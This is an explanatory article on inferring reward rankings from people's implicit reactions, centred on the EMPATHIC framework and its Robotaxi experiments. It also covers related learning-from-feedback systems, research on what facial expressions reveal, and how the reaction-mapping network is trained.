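# Inferring Reward Rankings from Facial Expressions, Gestures and Other Implicit Human Feedback

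## What does it mean to infer a reward ranking from implicit feedback?

Learning from implicit human feedback is the problem, in robotics and machine learning, of working out what a person wants from their reactions to a machine's behavior, such as smiles, frowns and head shakes. Usually the person doesn't intend to teach the machine anything. *The EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) defines the problem in general terms and presents EMPATHIC, a system that handles one version of it using a camera pointed at the person's face.

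Their main test task is a small computer game called Robotaxi. A yellow bus drives around an 8×8 grid, and at each time step it keeps its direction, turns left or turns right. The grid contains passengers, roadblocks and parked cars, with at most two of each at any time. The bus earns +6 for picking up a passenger, −1 for running into a roadblock and −5 for crashing into a parked car. Every other move is worth 0. An object disappears when the bus drives onto it, and another of the same kind appears on a random free square two time steps later. The person watching knows these values and has a financial stake in the bus's score, and the agent has to infer the values from the person's face.

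Suppose the agent knows the three values but not which object has which value. The values can be assigned to the objects in 3! = 6 ways, and each assignment is a reward ranking, which orders the objects from best to worst. Because the agent knows the values, a ranking also tells it what each object is worth. Only the top row of this table shows the true ranking.

| Worth +6 | Worth −1 | Worth −5 | Kendall's τ against the true ranking |
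|---|---|---|---|
| Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car | 1 |
| Passenger | Parked car | Roadblock | 0.33 |
| Roadblock | Passenger | Parked car | 0.33 |
| Roadblock | Parked car | Passenger | −0.33 |
| Parked car | Passenger | Roadblock | −0.33 |
| Parked car | Roadblock | Passenger | −1 |

Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of object pairs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If the agent swaps the roadblock and the parked car, two of the three pairs still agree, which gives (2 − 1)/3 = 0.33. The six values in the table sum to zero, so an agent that picks a ranking at random scores 0 on average. With three objects, a single guess can only score 1, 0.33, −0.33 or −1, so a figure such as 0.2 must be an average over several guesses.

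### Terms

An agent is anything that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. In Robotaxi, it is the program that steers the bus. Its policy is the rule by which it chooses, such as heading for the nearest passenger or turning at random. Formally, a policy gives a probability for each action in each situation. A reward function gives each outcome a number for how good it is, and an event is an outcome whose number is not zero, such as a pickup or a crash. The reward function that matters here is the human observer's own, and the game's score stands in for it. An observer who found crashes funny and cared little about a few dollars would have a reward function that differed from the game's score.

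Cui and colleagues define implicit feedback as any evaluative signal that people naturally give in social interaction without intending to communicate explicitly, such as facial expressions, tone of voice, and head and hand movements. Explicit feedback is what a person gives on purpose to teach or judge an agent, such as a button press, a demonstration or a stated preference. The distinction depends on the person's intention, so the same facial expression can be either kind. An observer who winces when the bus hits a parked car gives implicit feedback, but one who knows that the bus learns from faces and winces on purpose to teach it gives explicit feedback. Some authors use "implicit feedback" more narrowly, for what a trainer's silence implies when the trainer could have pressed a button and did not.

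Cui and colleagues expect implicit feedback to carry less information in a given time than deliberate teaching and to be harder to interpret, but it takes no extra effort because people produce it anyway. They present it as a complement to explicit teaching. In AIhub's *Interview with Kate Candon* (2025), Candon, who studies human-robot interaction, recalls starting her doctorate with the idea of learning from implicit feedback alone, which a lab mate's work on EMPATHIC had drawn her to. She now works with both implicit and explicit feedback.

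The remaining terms come from Bayesian statistics. Before the bus moves, the agent gives each of the six rankings a probability, called the prior. With no reason to favor any ranking, each prior is 1/6. The bus then hits a parked car, and the observer frowns and shakes their head. The likelihood of a ranking is how probable the observed data are if that ranking is true. It is presumably low for the two rankings that make a parked car worth +6, and higher for the other four. The agent multiplies each prior by its likelihood and rescales the six results so that they sum to 1. These updated probabilities are the posterior, which serves as the prior for the next event. In EMPATHIC, a trained network called the reaction mapping turns a short stretch of video into the probabilities used in this calculation.

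### The formal problem

Researchers usually describe a task like Robotaxi as a Markov decision process, which has six parts, ⟨S, A, T, R, d₀, γ⟩. S is the set of states (where the bus is, which way it faces, where the objects are) and A is the set of actions. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, R is the reward function, d₀ gives the probabilities of the starting states, and γ is a discount factor, at least 0 and below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. The agent looks for the policy with the highest expected return, where the return is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … and rₜ is the reward at step t. With γ = 0.95, the value the designers used to compute the bus's routes, the reward of 6 for a passenger ten steps away is worth about 3.6 now.

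To state the problem of learning from implicit human feedback, Cui and colleagues alter this list in two places. They replace R with Rᴴ, the reward function of a human H, which the agent cannot see. They then add a set Xᴴ of possible observations of that human, such as a second of video, and an observation function Ξ, which gives the probability of each observation x when the agent has behaved in a certain way and the human has a certain reward function:

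Ξ: P(x | s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, Rᴴ)

The full problem is ⟨S, A, T, Rᴴ, Xᴴ, Ξ, d₀, γ⟩. The goal is still the highest expected return, now measured by Rᴴ. This resembles a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model for an agent that cannot see the whole situation, such as a robot whose view is blocked by a wall. But the bus's program has the whole map and is missing only the value of each thing on it.

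Some of the assumptions behind the formula matter in practice. Cui and colleagues assume that Rᴴ stays constant but that reactions change over time, because they also depend on what the person has come to expect of the agent. The tenth crash may draw only a sigh, even though its reward is the same as the first's. The observations are also not synchronized with the agent's actions, so they don't show which action a given frown is responding to. Besides the map, the state has to include anything else that changes the probability of a reaction, such as the person's mood and other events in the room.

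Another difficulty remains even with more video. Ξ maps reward to facial expression, but the agent has to infer reward from expression. Suppose one observer loses money on parked cars and frowns at losses, while another gains money on parked cars and frowns at gains. Both frown at every parked car, so their recordings are identical, and an agent that knows neither what people want nor how their faces work cannot tell them apart. Some knowledge of Ξ therefore has to come from outside the recordings. A designer can stipulate it, for example by assuming that a smile means approval, or estimate it from people whose wishes are already known. EMPATHIC does the latter, and pays its observers according to the bus's score so that their wishes are more or less known.

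### Reward, label or evidence

If the bus turns left into a parked car and the observer grimaces, a learning system can treat the grimace as the reward itself, as a label for the last action, or as evidence about a hidden reward function. These uses are easy to confuse, and they lead the agent to behave differently.

When a person's reaction serves as the reward, the designer converts it into a number, such as −1 for a grimace, and the agent looks for the policy that earns the highest total over time. Sometimes the designer adds these numbers to a reward that the task already supplies. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues, 2020) describes a 2007 system by Joost Broekens that mapped facial expressions to fixed numbers and added them to a robot's ordinary reward. The person wore nine stickers on their face to help the system recognize expressions. In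 *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025), decoded neural responses provided a dense reward signal for a simulated robot arm that had to move objects past obstacles. The arm did much better than one with only sparse rewards, and about as well as one with a dense reward that did not come from a person.

If the grimace is instead read as a label, it means that turning left was a bad move in that situation. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, built their TAMER framework (Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement) on this reading. A TAMER agent fits a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts the trainer's signal for action a in state s, then takes the action with the highest prediction, without adding up future signals. Knox and Stone argue that an attentive trainer has already considered a move's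 long-term effects before judging it, so the judgment "is a direct label on recent state-action pairs" and summing over the future would waste computation. Ĥ predicts how the person will respond to a move, but not whether they respond that way because of the car, the detour or the missed passenger.

If the agent treats the grimace as evidence, it raises the probability of the rankings that put the parked car at the bottom and lowers the probability of those that put it at the top. It then plans with the most probable of the six rankings. Because a parked car is worth the same everywhere, the plan covers the whole map, including places where nobody has reacted. A single misleading reaction does limited damage, since later ones can outweigh it. However, the agent needs a list of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and a usable model of how reactions depend on reward.

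Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) generalise the evidential reading in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat demonstrations, comparisons, and even pushing a robot away or switching it off as choices that a person makes, often implicitly, based on a reward function, so each choice is evidence about that function. A wince fits this scheme poorly, because people do not normally choose to wince. EMPATHIC also treats behaviour as evidence, but it does not assume that people choose their facial expressions rationally. It learns from recordings which reactions tend to accompany which rewards.

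### Earlier systems, and what EMPATHIC changed

In the 2009 version of TAMER, trainers gave feedback deliberately, by pressing a button or saying "yes" or "no", and the agent did not use their facial expressions. It skipped its update whenever no signal came, because the trainer might have stopped paying attention. Later researchers added facial expressions largely to spare trainers from pressing buttons. Li and colleagues note that trainers in several TAMER studies gave plenty of feedback early on and very little afterwards.

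Veeriah, Pilarski and Sutton (2016), in *Face valuing*, had an agent choose a grip for an object, a task modelled on controlling a prosthetic hand. The user pressed a button, which gave a reward of −5, whenever the agent misbehaved. The agent's only other input was the position of 23 points around the user's eyebrows and mouth, from which it learned to predict future reward. This doesn't fit neatly into any of the three uses, because the button supplies the reward and the face is used to predict it. In a test in which every episode brought a new object, the user pressed the button about 137 times over 15 episodes, against about 624 times for an agent that could not see the face. But the agent had learned nothing about grips. It kept switching from one to the next until the user's expression signalled it to proceed, so without the face it would have had no basis for choosing. All the data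 came from one well-trained user, whom the experimenters had asked to be as expressive as possible.

Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, returned to labels and combined them with ordinary reward. Their agent keeps two estimates for each action, Q̂ for the long-term reward from the task and Ĥ for the person's feedback, and takes the action with the highest weighted sum of the two. The weight on Ĥ shrinks at every step, so the person's feedback guides early exploration and the task reward has more influence later. In a demonstration with a small robot car in a physical maze, a fixed rule converted a face classifier's output into feedback, counting "happy" as +1 and anger, contempt, disgust, fear and sadness each as −1. The classifier got the sign wrong about 15% of the time, but Arakawa and colleagues report that the car still learned the maze well. Their systematic comparisons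 used simulated observers in two grid games, so the car demonstration is their only evidence from real faces.

Li and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, recruiting 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, aged 6 to 72, to train a TAMER agent to play a version of Super Mario. They kept the data from 498 participants, all of whom trained the agent with two keys. The experimenters told the 254 participants in two of the four conditions that their facial expressions would also train the agent. In fact, only the keypresses reached the agent, because reading faces reliably in real time in a busy museum was too hard. Li and colleagues later trained a network to predict from a person's face whether the accompanying keypress was positive or negative, and showed in simulation that an agent could learn from these predictions alone.

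In all of this work somebody was teaching on purpose, but nobody asked EMPATHIC's 17 observers to teach. The experimenters welcomed them to an imaginary city where people live off the earnings of hired robots, gave them $12 in poker chips, and charged them $4 to lease a bus for each of three rounds. Each observer then watched alone as the bus won or lost them money. The experimenters said only that the observers' reactions would be "recorded for research purposes". Li and colleagues needed keypresses to label facial expressions, whereas Cui and colleagues took their labels from the game, which records when the bus hits a parked car and how much money that costs. Their method therefore needs no explicit feedback in training or in use.

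Cui and colleagues say that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to attempt learning from people not explicitly told to teach or react. The claim seems fair if read narrowly. Cui, Zhang and colleagues overstate the contrast in *Demonstration of the EMPATHIC Framework for Task Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, where they write that the earlier studies, including Li's, explicitly asked participants to teach with their faces. Nearly half of the museum visitors had no such instruction, though they were still training deliberately with their fingers. A robot tutor that Li and colleagues mention in their review is harder to reconcile with the claim. It drew a reward from the facial expressions and engagement of 34 preschool children over two months, and the children took part as pupils. But that robot's goal was the child's good mood and engagement, whereas EMPATHIC uses mood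 to infer what a passenger or a parked car is worth to the person watching.

Unlike someone glancing at a vacuum cleaner at home, EMPATHIC's observers knew that they were on camera and that their reactions were of interest, and they had nothing else to look at. Even so, leaving out the instruction probably made their faces harder to read. Li and colleagues found that people who believed their expressions counted tended to exaggerate them, which made the matching keypresses easier to predict.

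## What do faces and gestures reveal about reward?

A network can learn about reward from faces only if the faces carry information about it. To check whether they do, the six members of the EMPATHIC team tried to infer the rewards themselves, in what Cui and colleagues call a human proxy test. Each of them watched one shortened Robotaxi episode from each of the 17 observers, with the observer's face playing alongside the game. Colors hid what the objects were, a dark green circle replaced the bus, and the background took on the color of the last object the bus had hit. The team members then ranked the three colors by reward. The bus's route revealed little about the rewards, because its program picked targets at random from all three kinds of object.

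| Team member | Mean τ over 17 observers | p-value | Pairs in the right order, out of 51 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.569 | 0.004 | 40 |
| B | 0.294 | 0.059 | 33 |
| C | 0.255 | 0.123 | 32 |
| D | 0.216 | 0.185 | 31 |
| E | 0.098 | 0.319 | 28 |
| F | −0.176 | 0.179 | 21 |
| Mean | 0.209 | 0.078 | 30.8 |

The last column converts τ into a count of correctly ordered pairs. Seventeen rankings of three objects contain 51 pairs, and guessing would get about half of them right. The p-values come from testing each person's 17 scores against guessing. Running six tests makes a low p-value more likely to occur by chance, so Cui and colleagues also applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by the number of tests. Only A's p-value is below the corrected threshold of 0.0083.

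A's score is good evidence that the recordings contain information about the ranking, but poor evidence of how well people in general read such faces. All six had helped design the study and knew that one object was good and two were bad. They also watched the same 17 observers, so how easy or hard those observers were to read affected all six scores. As a group, the six put about 60% of the pairs in the right order, which could still be luck (p = 0.078). F may have consistently misread the observers or just been unlucky, and 17 episodes are too few to tell.

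Someone who always spotted the passenger and tossed a coin for the other two objects would average 0.67, which is higher than even A's score. The test therefore can't establish that anyone could tell a roadblock from a parked car.

### Frowns, nods and smiles

While ranking the objects, the team noticed seven gestures that seemed to help: smile, pout, eyebrow-raise, eyebrow-frown, head nod, head shake and eye-roll. Two team members then marked the video frames where each gesture began and ended, and whether it looked positive, negative or neutral. They couldn't see the game, so knowing that the bus had just crashed, for example, couldn't influence their labels. They didn't check how well they agreed, because the team wanted the labels only to help train the network. The patterns below therefore depend on two people's judgments of what counts as each gesture.

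Cui and colleagues compared the timing of gestures with events in the game and found that frowns tended to follow losses and nods tended to follow pickups. In both cases, the events were most frequent about 1.5 seconds before the gesture began. Smiles made up a large share of the gestures but were not strongly associated with good or bad events. This casts doubt on the approach of several earlier systems, including the robot car of Arakawa and colleagues, which counted a happy face as approval. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that the result may be specific to their game.

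The team also plotted the −1 events and the −5 events separately around each gesture. For most gestures, the two histograms had nearly the same shape. Hitting a parked car lost the observer five times as much as hitting a roadblock, but it was hard to tell from a single frown or head shake which one the bus had hit. This makes the lower half of the ranking much harder to recover than the top. Combinations of gestures, or their intensity, might separate the two losses better.

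Across all seven gestures, reactions mostly began between 2.8 seconds before an event and 3.6 seconds after it. Viewers could react early because they could see the bus heading for a parked car, but these early reactions make it even harder to match a frown to a crash. Cui and colleagues used this range to limit their search for the stretch of video to use as the network's input.

### People smile at things they dislike

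The weak result for smiles is less surprising than it seems. Hoque, McDuff and Picard (2012) compared acted and real frustration in *Exploring Temporal Patterns in Classifying Frustrated and Delighted Smiles*. In their first experiment, 15 employees of a large company described a frustrating experience to an on-screen cartoon figure that encouraged them to show frustration in their face and voice. They did not smile in 90% of these acted cases.

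For the second experiment, Hoque and colleagues recruited 27 new people and told them that they were testing a web form. The form repeatedly rejected their answers, first because of the date format and then because a text field had fewer than 500 characters. A large timer ran in the middle of the screen, next to a false claim that 94.5% of earlier participants had finished within two minutes. Participants then faced nearly impossible image puzzles, and the program rejected whatever they typed. They smiled in 90% of these cases, though they reported feeling strongly frustrated. Afterwards they watched a video of a baby laughing, so that their delighted smiles could be used for comparison.

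This is fairly close to Robotaxi, where a person also watches a machine perform badly and can't do much about it. Human judges did worse than chance at classifying the smiles of frustrated people, but a classifier that used the way each smile developed over time told frustrated from delighted smiles with 92% accuracy. So a low score from human viewers, such as E's or F's, doesn't prove that a recording lacks information. The result also suggests that a system needs moving images, since a label such as "smile" leaves out how the smile developed.

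Embarrassment was another source of stray smiles in Hoque and colleagues' pilot study. Many participants felt awkward when they first looked at the camera and laughed, whatever the experimenters were trying to make them feel. The researchers added a second warm-up question to get past this. EMPATHIC's observers were also on camera, but they first drove the bus themselves in a practice session, which may have helped them settle.

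### Emotions, audiences and the argument over faces

Psychologists have argued for decades about what facial movements indicate. The older view, basic emotion theory, holds that a few emotions, such as anger, fear and happiness, each have a characteristic facial expression. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues, 2019) concludes that the link is real but too weak and variable to diagnose an emotion from a face. It draws on a meta-analysis of 47 studies with 3,599 participants. In studies that measured how intensely people made the predicted expression, its correlation with the emotion averaged 0.32. In studies that counted how often people made it during an emotional event, the average was 19%.

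Even a rate of 19% can be useful to an agent that treats reactions as evidence, depending on how often people make the same face at other kinds of events. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an observer frowns at 20% of crashes and 5% of pickups. Most crashes draw no frown, but each frown multiplies the odds that the event was a crash rather than a pickup by four, and several frowns together are strong evidence. If the observer also frowned at 20% of pickups, a frown wouldn't help the agent tell the two apart. Barrett and colleagues point out that most published studies don't report the rate for other kinds of events, so we can't tell from the literature how strong the evidence from a frown is. EMPATHIC's recordings provide both rates, though only for people and settings like those recorded.

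Crivelli and Fridlund (2018), in *Facial Displays Are Tools for Social Influence*, go further and deny that faces express inner states at all. They argue that people move their faces to change what others do, smiling to invite play or friendliness, pouting to ask for help or protection, and scowling to press the other party to give in. They cite an observational study in which bowlers smiled when they turned round to face their friends, not when they made a strike. In two studies of winning judo fighters, only 8 of 55 winners in one and 25 of 119 in the other produced the smile that psychologists associate with genuine happiness. All eight did so while interacting with someone, and across the two studies contact with an audience predicted these smiles better than how happy the fighters said they were.

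EMPATHIC's observers watched alone, with no other person to influence. Crivelli and Fridlund argue that people by themselves still treat many things as company, and make faces at computers that crash and vending machines that keep their change. They expect these faces to be briefer and less varied than faces aimed at people. If they are right, a scowl at the agent, a yellow bus in a grid game, is closer to a complaint than to a symptom of anger. It would still carry information about reward, since people complain about outcomes they don't want. How much it carries would depend on whether the observer treats the agent as something worth complaining to, which may not be true of a bus in a grid game.

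In one successful project, people taught a robot the names of objects while a camera recorded how they reacted when it got a name right or wrong. The researchers labeled each clip by whether the robot had succeeded, not by what emotion the person felt, and built a separate face model for each participant. The system recognized success and failure about as accurately as the average human viewer. However, the participants' reactions were probably clearer because they were teaching on purpose.

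Basic emotion theory has many supporters, and they have answers to much of this. Crivelli and Fridlund themselves report a poll of hundreds of prominent emotion researchers in which 80% agreed that some facial displays are universal expressions of emotion. *When You're Smiling*, an article on posed expressions, describes the supporters' view that each emotion has a core facial configuration. People depart from it because they follow social rules about what to show, suppress what they feel, or belong to a culture with its own habits. On this view, the frustrated user smiles at the web form out of politeness. The supporters also have cross-cultural data. *Social perception inferences of computer-generated faces*, a comparison of Indian and American participants, cites a study across 27 countries that found significant agreement about which of six expressions goes with which emotion.

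Crivelli and Fridlund reply that researchers invoke these social rules only when people fail to make the predicted face, which makes the theory hard to refute. They seem right about this. The evidence from 27 countries also concerns what people think a face means, whereas an agent needs to know which faces people make when something good or bad happens to them. Barrett and colleagues found that people posing an emotion come much closer to the textbook face than people feeling one. In *Professional actors demonstrate variability, not stereotypical expressions*, actors posed in response to detailed scenarios covering 13 emotion categories, but even their faces were moderately consistent and distinctive only for fear, happiness and surprise.

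A third approach, appraisal theory, may suit the problem better than the other two. Scherer, Ellgring and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Facial Expression of Emotion and Observer Inference*, describe it as the claim that single elements of an expression follow directly from how a person evaluates an event. The person evaluates whether the event matters to their goals, which is close to what a reward function records, and also how novel it is. A system that infers reward from faces would have to separate signs of novelty from signs of relevance to goals.

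EMPATHIC doesn't require this dispute to be settled, because its network never has to identify an emotion. The dispute matters more for how well the learned relation will transfer to other tasks. If every emotion has a core facial expression, a network trained on one task should learn something that holds in others. If facial expressions are instead signals people use to steer a particular interaction, designers may have to collect new recordings whenever the agent, the audience or the stakes change.

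### Differences between cultures and persons

The meaning of a raised eyebrow, one of EMPATHIC's seven gestures, varies by culture. Barrett and colleagues describe the quick eyebrow flash as a greeting between friends in the United States and Europe, a general "yes" in Samoa, and an impolite way for adults to greet each other in Japan. According to Crivelli and Fridlund, the wide-eyed, gasping face that Western textbooks label as fear is a threat in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea, where wood carvings of menacing witches have shown it for more than a century. *Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies with the Hadza of northern Tanzania that also found little evidence that people everywhere read the same emotions into the same faces.

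Most of this work concerns how people interpret faces. Barrett and colleagues looked for studies that systematically measured the faces people in remote small-scale societies make during emotional events, but found none. So for much of the world there is no basis for saying whether a nod or a frown would track reward as it did in Robotaxi. EMPATHIC's sample is narrow even for university research. Its 17 observers were mostly computer science students aged 18 to 28, and 13 had studied AI but not worked in it.

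Individuals within this group differed too. When Cui and colleagues later ran their network on the episodes from the proxy test, it mostly did badly on the observers whom the human proxies had found difficult and well on those they had found easy. The simplest explanation is that some people show less than others, though the network and the humans could have failed for different reasons. If some people do show less, a better network would help only to a limited extent. Cui and colleagues expect that a single mapping can work across people and that training on a particular user would improve it.

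### When people notice a mistake but don't show it

A more recent study had much less encouraging results than the proxy test. In *Why Robots Are Bad at Detecting Their Mistakes*, Janssens, De Bock and colleagues (2025) tested whether a robot could tell from a person's face that it had just said something wrong. Forty people each had six conversations about cooking recipes with Furhat, a robot with a face projected onto its head. The script included four kinds of mistake: interrupting, saying too much, saying too little and making an irrelevant comment. After replying to each utterance, the person pressed a button to record whether they had perceived a mistake. The labels therefore came from the participants themselves, whereas most earlier studies had relied on outside raters or had assumed that people noticed every scripted error.

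The conversations yielded 2,600 short exchanges, and people marked 27.2% of them as containing a mistake. Janssens and colleagues tried several networks on the video and measured each by the area under its ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that the network scores a randomly chosen exchange with a mistake higher than a randomly chosen one without. Guessing gives 0.5, and the best network reached 0.48. To check that the method worked, they trained the same kind of network on 139 short internet clips of people looking either neutral or plainly confused, and it reached 0.78.

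Janssens and colleagues then showed 20 of the exchanges, without sound, to 17 people unfamiliar with the study. These raters correctly judged whether the robot had made a mistake 56% of the time on average, with individual scores from 35% to 70%. Since only 6 of the 20 clips contained a mistake, a rater who always answered "no mistake" would also have scored 70%. Agreement among the raters was −0.012, where 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers conclude that people often notice a robot's mistake without communicating it to the robot.

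These results come from small samples. The test set contained a tenth of the exchanges, with each participant's data kept together, so the AUC of 0.48 is based on only about four people. The network also received only three seconds of each exchange, which an algorithm had selected as the moments with the most facial movement. When checked against 49 moments marked by hand, the algorithm found 30. But none of this explains why the human raters also failed, since they watched the full exchanges.

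A more likely explanation for the gap between this study and EMPATHIC is the difference in stakes. A mistake about a recipe had no real consequences for the participants, who probably expected the robot to make some mistakes. They also had a button for complaints, which may have made frowning unnecessary, and the robot never responded to their faces. Janssens and colleagues raise all of these possibilities. Robotaxi's observers, by contrast, lost real money at each crash and had no other way to object. No experiment here changed only the stakes, so this explanation remains a guess. If it is right, faces may reveal little about most errors by household robots, because those errors have minor consequences.

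The tasks also differed. The EMPATHIC team could watch several collisions with the same color before deciding its value, while the raters in the robot study had to judge each exchange by itself. Pooling reactions helps only if each one provides at least weak evidence, and an AUC of 0.48 gives no sign of any.

### Hands and bodies

The seven gestures that Cui and colleagues annotated for EMPATHIC all involve the face or head, not the hands or posture, and they leave gaze and other gestures to future work. Janssens and colleagues summarize a study in which Trung and colleagues tracked the head and shoulders of people building with Lego under a robot's instructions. Their models reached an AUC of up to 0.66. They could detect technical failures, but they did worse when the robot broke a social norm and when they were tested on new people. The result is modest, and it doesn't extend to ranking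 outcomes by reward. In the recipe conversations, the raters could see the person's torso as well as the face, but they still did poorly.

One study suggests that bodies deserve more attention. In *Body cues, not facial expressions, discriminate between intense positive and negative emotions*, Aviezer and colleagues (2012) showed people either the faces or the bodies of others at moments of extreme emotion. According to The Conversation's *Are you furious?*, the pictures showed professional tennis players who had just won or lost an important point. Viewers could tell good moments from bad ones by the body alone but not by the face alone. Princeton University's *Don't read my lips!* (2013) reports that when the researchers put winning faces on losing bodies and the reverse, viewers mostly went by the body. For example, they tended to call the feeling negative when they saw a winner's face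 on a defeated body.

The result for bodies has held up reasonably well. The entry of the same title in FORRT's online atlas of replications lists a successful one from 2018, in which viewers again rated winning bodies more positively than losing ones. It also lists a set of five experiments from 2026 that reproduced the effect on how positive or negative the pictures seemed but only partly confirmed the other findings.

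It is less clear how this applies to an agent that watches its user. The tennis pictures were stills, so they lacked the timing that separated frustrated from delighted smiles in the web-form experiment. They also showed moments of extreme emotion, when winners' and losers' faces may look more alike than they do in milder moments, whereas Robotaxi's observers had only a few dollars at stake. Filming the observers' hands and shoulders might have captured useful information, or they might have just kept still in front of the screen.

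## How is a model trained to read reactions?

EMPATHIC's reaction mapping is a small neural network that takes a few seconds of a person's facial and head movements and outputs a probability for each of three reward values (+6, −1 and −5). Cui and colleagues trained it by supervised learning, in which an algorithm adjusted the network's weights to bring its outputs closer to the right answers for many stretches of video. Those answers came from the game's records, so much of the experiment's design went into making the observers care about the bus's score.

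### Recordings with known rewards

Each of the 17 observers watched three Robotaxi episodes of 200 time steps, which produced 51 recordings. Each point in the game was worth one dollar to the observer. After each episode, the experimenters added or took away poker chips, and at the end the observers exchanged their chips for a gift card of the same value. Leasing the bus three times used up each observer's initial $12, so their payout from Robotaxi depended entirely on how the bus performed.

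The team used chips to make gains and losses feel more tangible. They also let each observer choose a vehicle before every episode, hoping people would become attached to the one they picked. The observers didn't know that their choice changed only the vehicle's appearance. Cui and colleagues admit that they were guessing about the effect of both measures. If an observer still wanted something other than a high score, some of the labels were wrong, and no one could tell from the recording.

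The bus also had to drive badly enough to be useful. A bus that played well would have collected mostly passengers and given the network few reactions to crashes. The program that drove it therefore switched between three policies, each of which pursued a different kind of object. To produce them, the team computed near-optimal routes for three different sets of rewards:

| Policy | Passenger | Roadblock | Parked car |
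|---|---|---|---|
| Go for passengers | +6 | −1 | −5 |
| Go for roadblocks | −1 | +6 | −5 |
| Go for parked cars | −1 | −5 | +6 |

The program computed its routes by value iteration, which repeatedly updates an estimate of the future reward available from each position. To keep the computation manageable, it assumed that no objects would appear or disappear. Even with this simplification, the bus almost always took the shortest path to an object of the target type.

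At the start of an episode and after each collision, the program picked one of the three policies at random, with equal probability. At every other step, it had a 10% chance of picking again. A third of these picks returned the same policy, so on a ten-step trip the bus had about an even chance of changing its target at least once. Cui and colleagues expected the switching to draw more reactions, because the bus would seem to follow a plan and then abandon it. But the switching may also have made the training data noisier. If the bus turns away from a passenger at the last moment and then hits a roadblock, the observer may still be frowning about the passenger, and the network is trained on that frown as if it were a reaction to the roadblock.

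### From video to numbers

The camera recorded 30 frames per second. Cui and colleagues used OpenFace 2.0, an existing open-source toolkit, to turn each frame into a list of numbers instead of giving their network the images themselves. Most of the numbers describe facial action units, which are coded movements of particular face muscles, such as raising the outer brow. OpenFace estimates whether each of 18 units is active and how intense 17 of them are, which makes 35 numbers per frame. Another six numbers give the position and rotation of the head relative to the camera.

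The head measurements need more processing because people sit at different heights and distances, and the camera may move between sessions. The system keeps a running average of the head's pose and subtracts it from every new frame, which leaves mostly movement. It then applies a Fourier transform to the latest 50 frames, or about 1.7 seconds. A Fourier transform describes a signal as a sum of regular oscillations and gives the strength of each one. When someone nods twice a second, the up-and-down rotation of their head has a strong component near two cycles per second. A head shake produces a similar component in the side-to-side rotation, while a slow slump in the chair appears mainly at the lowest frequencies. The network therefore doesn't have to learn to detect repeated movements from a few dozen recordings.

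Finally, the system merges groups of consecutive frames by max pooling, which keeps only the largest value of each feature in a group. This preserves brief movements, such as an eyebrow raised for a few frames, that averaging would dilute. Cui and colleagues note that some spontaneous expressions last less than half a second. But pooling discards the order of movements within a group, so it may lose some of the fine timing that distinguished frustrated from delighted smiles in the experiment by Hoque and colleagues.

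### Thirteen frames in, three probabilities out

For each collision, the network receives a window of pooled frames. The best window in the team's search contained the collision frame and the 12 frames after it, so the agent cannot evaluate a collision until those later frames arrive. This delay is at most about 3.6 seconds, the latest window end that the search considered.

The best window contained no earlier frames, which is a little surprising because observers often began to react before the bus hit anything. The input still includes some early head movements, because the Fourier transform at the moment of the collision covers the previous 1.7 seconds, but it leaves out a frown that ended before the collision. The earlier frames may have contained too many leftover reactions to previous events, or the search may have had too little data to identify the best window reliably.

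The 13 frames provide 455 numbers about facial action units (35 per frame) and 702 about head motion (54 per frame). The network encodes the two sets separately, reducing the facial numbers to 64 and the head numbers to 32. It then passes the combined 96 numbers through a multilayer perceptron, a stack of layers in which every unit connects to every unit of the next layer. These layers have 128, 128, 64 and 8 units. Layers of these sizes give the network about 90,000 adjustable weights, which is small by current standards.

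The last layer produces a score z for each of the three reward values, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + exp(z₃))

Scores of 1, 0 and 0, for example, become probabilities of about 0.58, 0.21 and 0.21.

Cui and colleagues trained the network only on moments when the bus had hit an object, so none of its three outputs means "nothing happened". The agent must know from some other source that an event has occurred. This is easy in Robotaxi, where the program has the whole map, but would be harder for a household robot that had offended someone without detecting it. The team left out uneventful steps because two neighboring steps have almost the same video but can have different labels, which makes them hard to learn from. Collisions are less affected because they usually have some uneventful steps between them. Cui and colleagues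 suspect that the same problem is why they failed to predict other quantities, such as whether a move was optimal.

### What the training optimizes

Training adjusts the weights, written θ, to make a single number as small as possible. This number, the loss, has three parts:

L(θ) = −y · log softmax(z) − λ₁ y_bin · log softmax(z_bin) + λ₂ ‖a − o‖₂

The term −y · log softmax(z) is the cross-entropy. The label y is 1 for the correct reward value and 0 for the other two, so the term reduces to minus the logarithm of the probability the network assigned to the correct value. If the bus picked up a passenger and the network assigned +6 a probability of 0.7, the cross-entropy is 0.36. At a probability of 0.1 it is 2.30, so confident mistakes produce a high cross-entropy. Assigning a probability of one third to each value always gives 1.10.

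Cross-entropy also encourages probabilities that match real frequencies. If 60% of the occurrences of a movement pattern follow a +6 pickup, the network minimizes its average loss by giving +6 a probability of 0.6 for that pattern. An agent that combines many reactions needs these probabilities to decide how much each reaction should count. With so few observers, the probabilities could still be too high or too low for new people.

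The middle term merges −1 and −5 into a single negative class and penalizes the network for getting the sign wrong. The last term belongs to an auxiliary task, used only during training, in which the network also predicts which gestures two members of the team had marked in each frame. Each frame has ten yes-or-no marks, presumably the seven gestures plus the three labels for positive, negative and neutral, so a window has 130. The vector a contains the human marks and o contains the network's predictions. λ₁ and λ₂ are the weights of these two terms, and the search gave values of 2 and 1.

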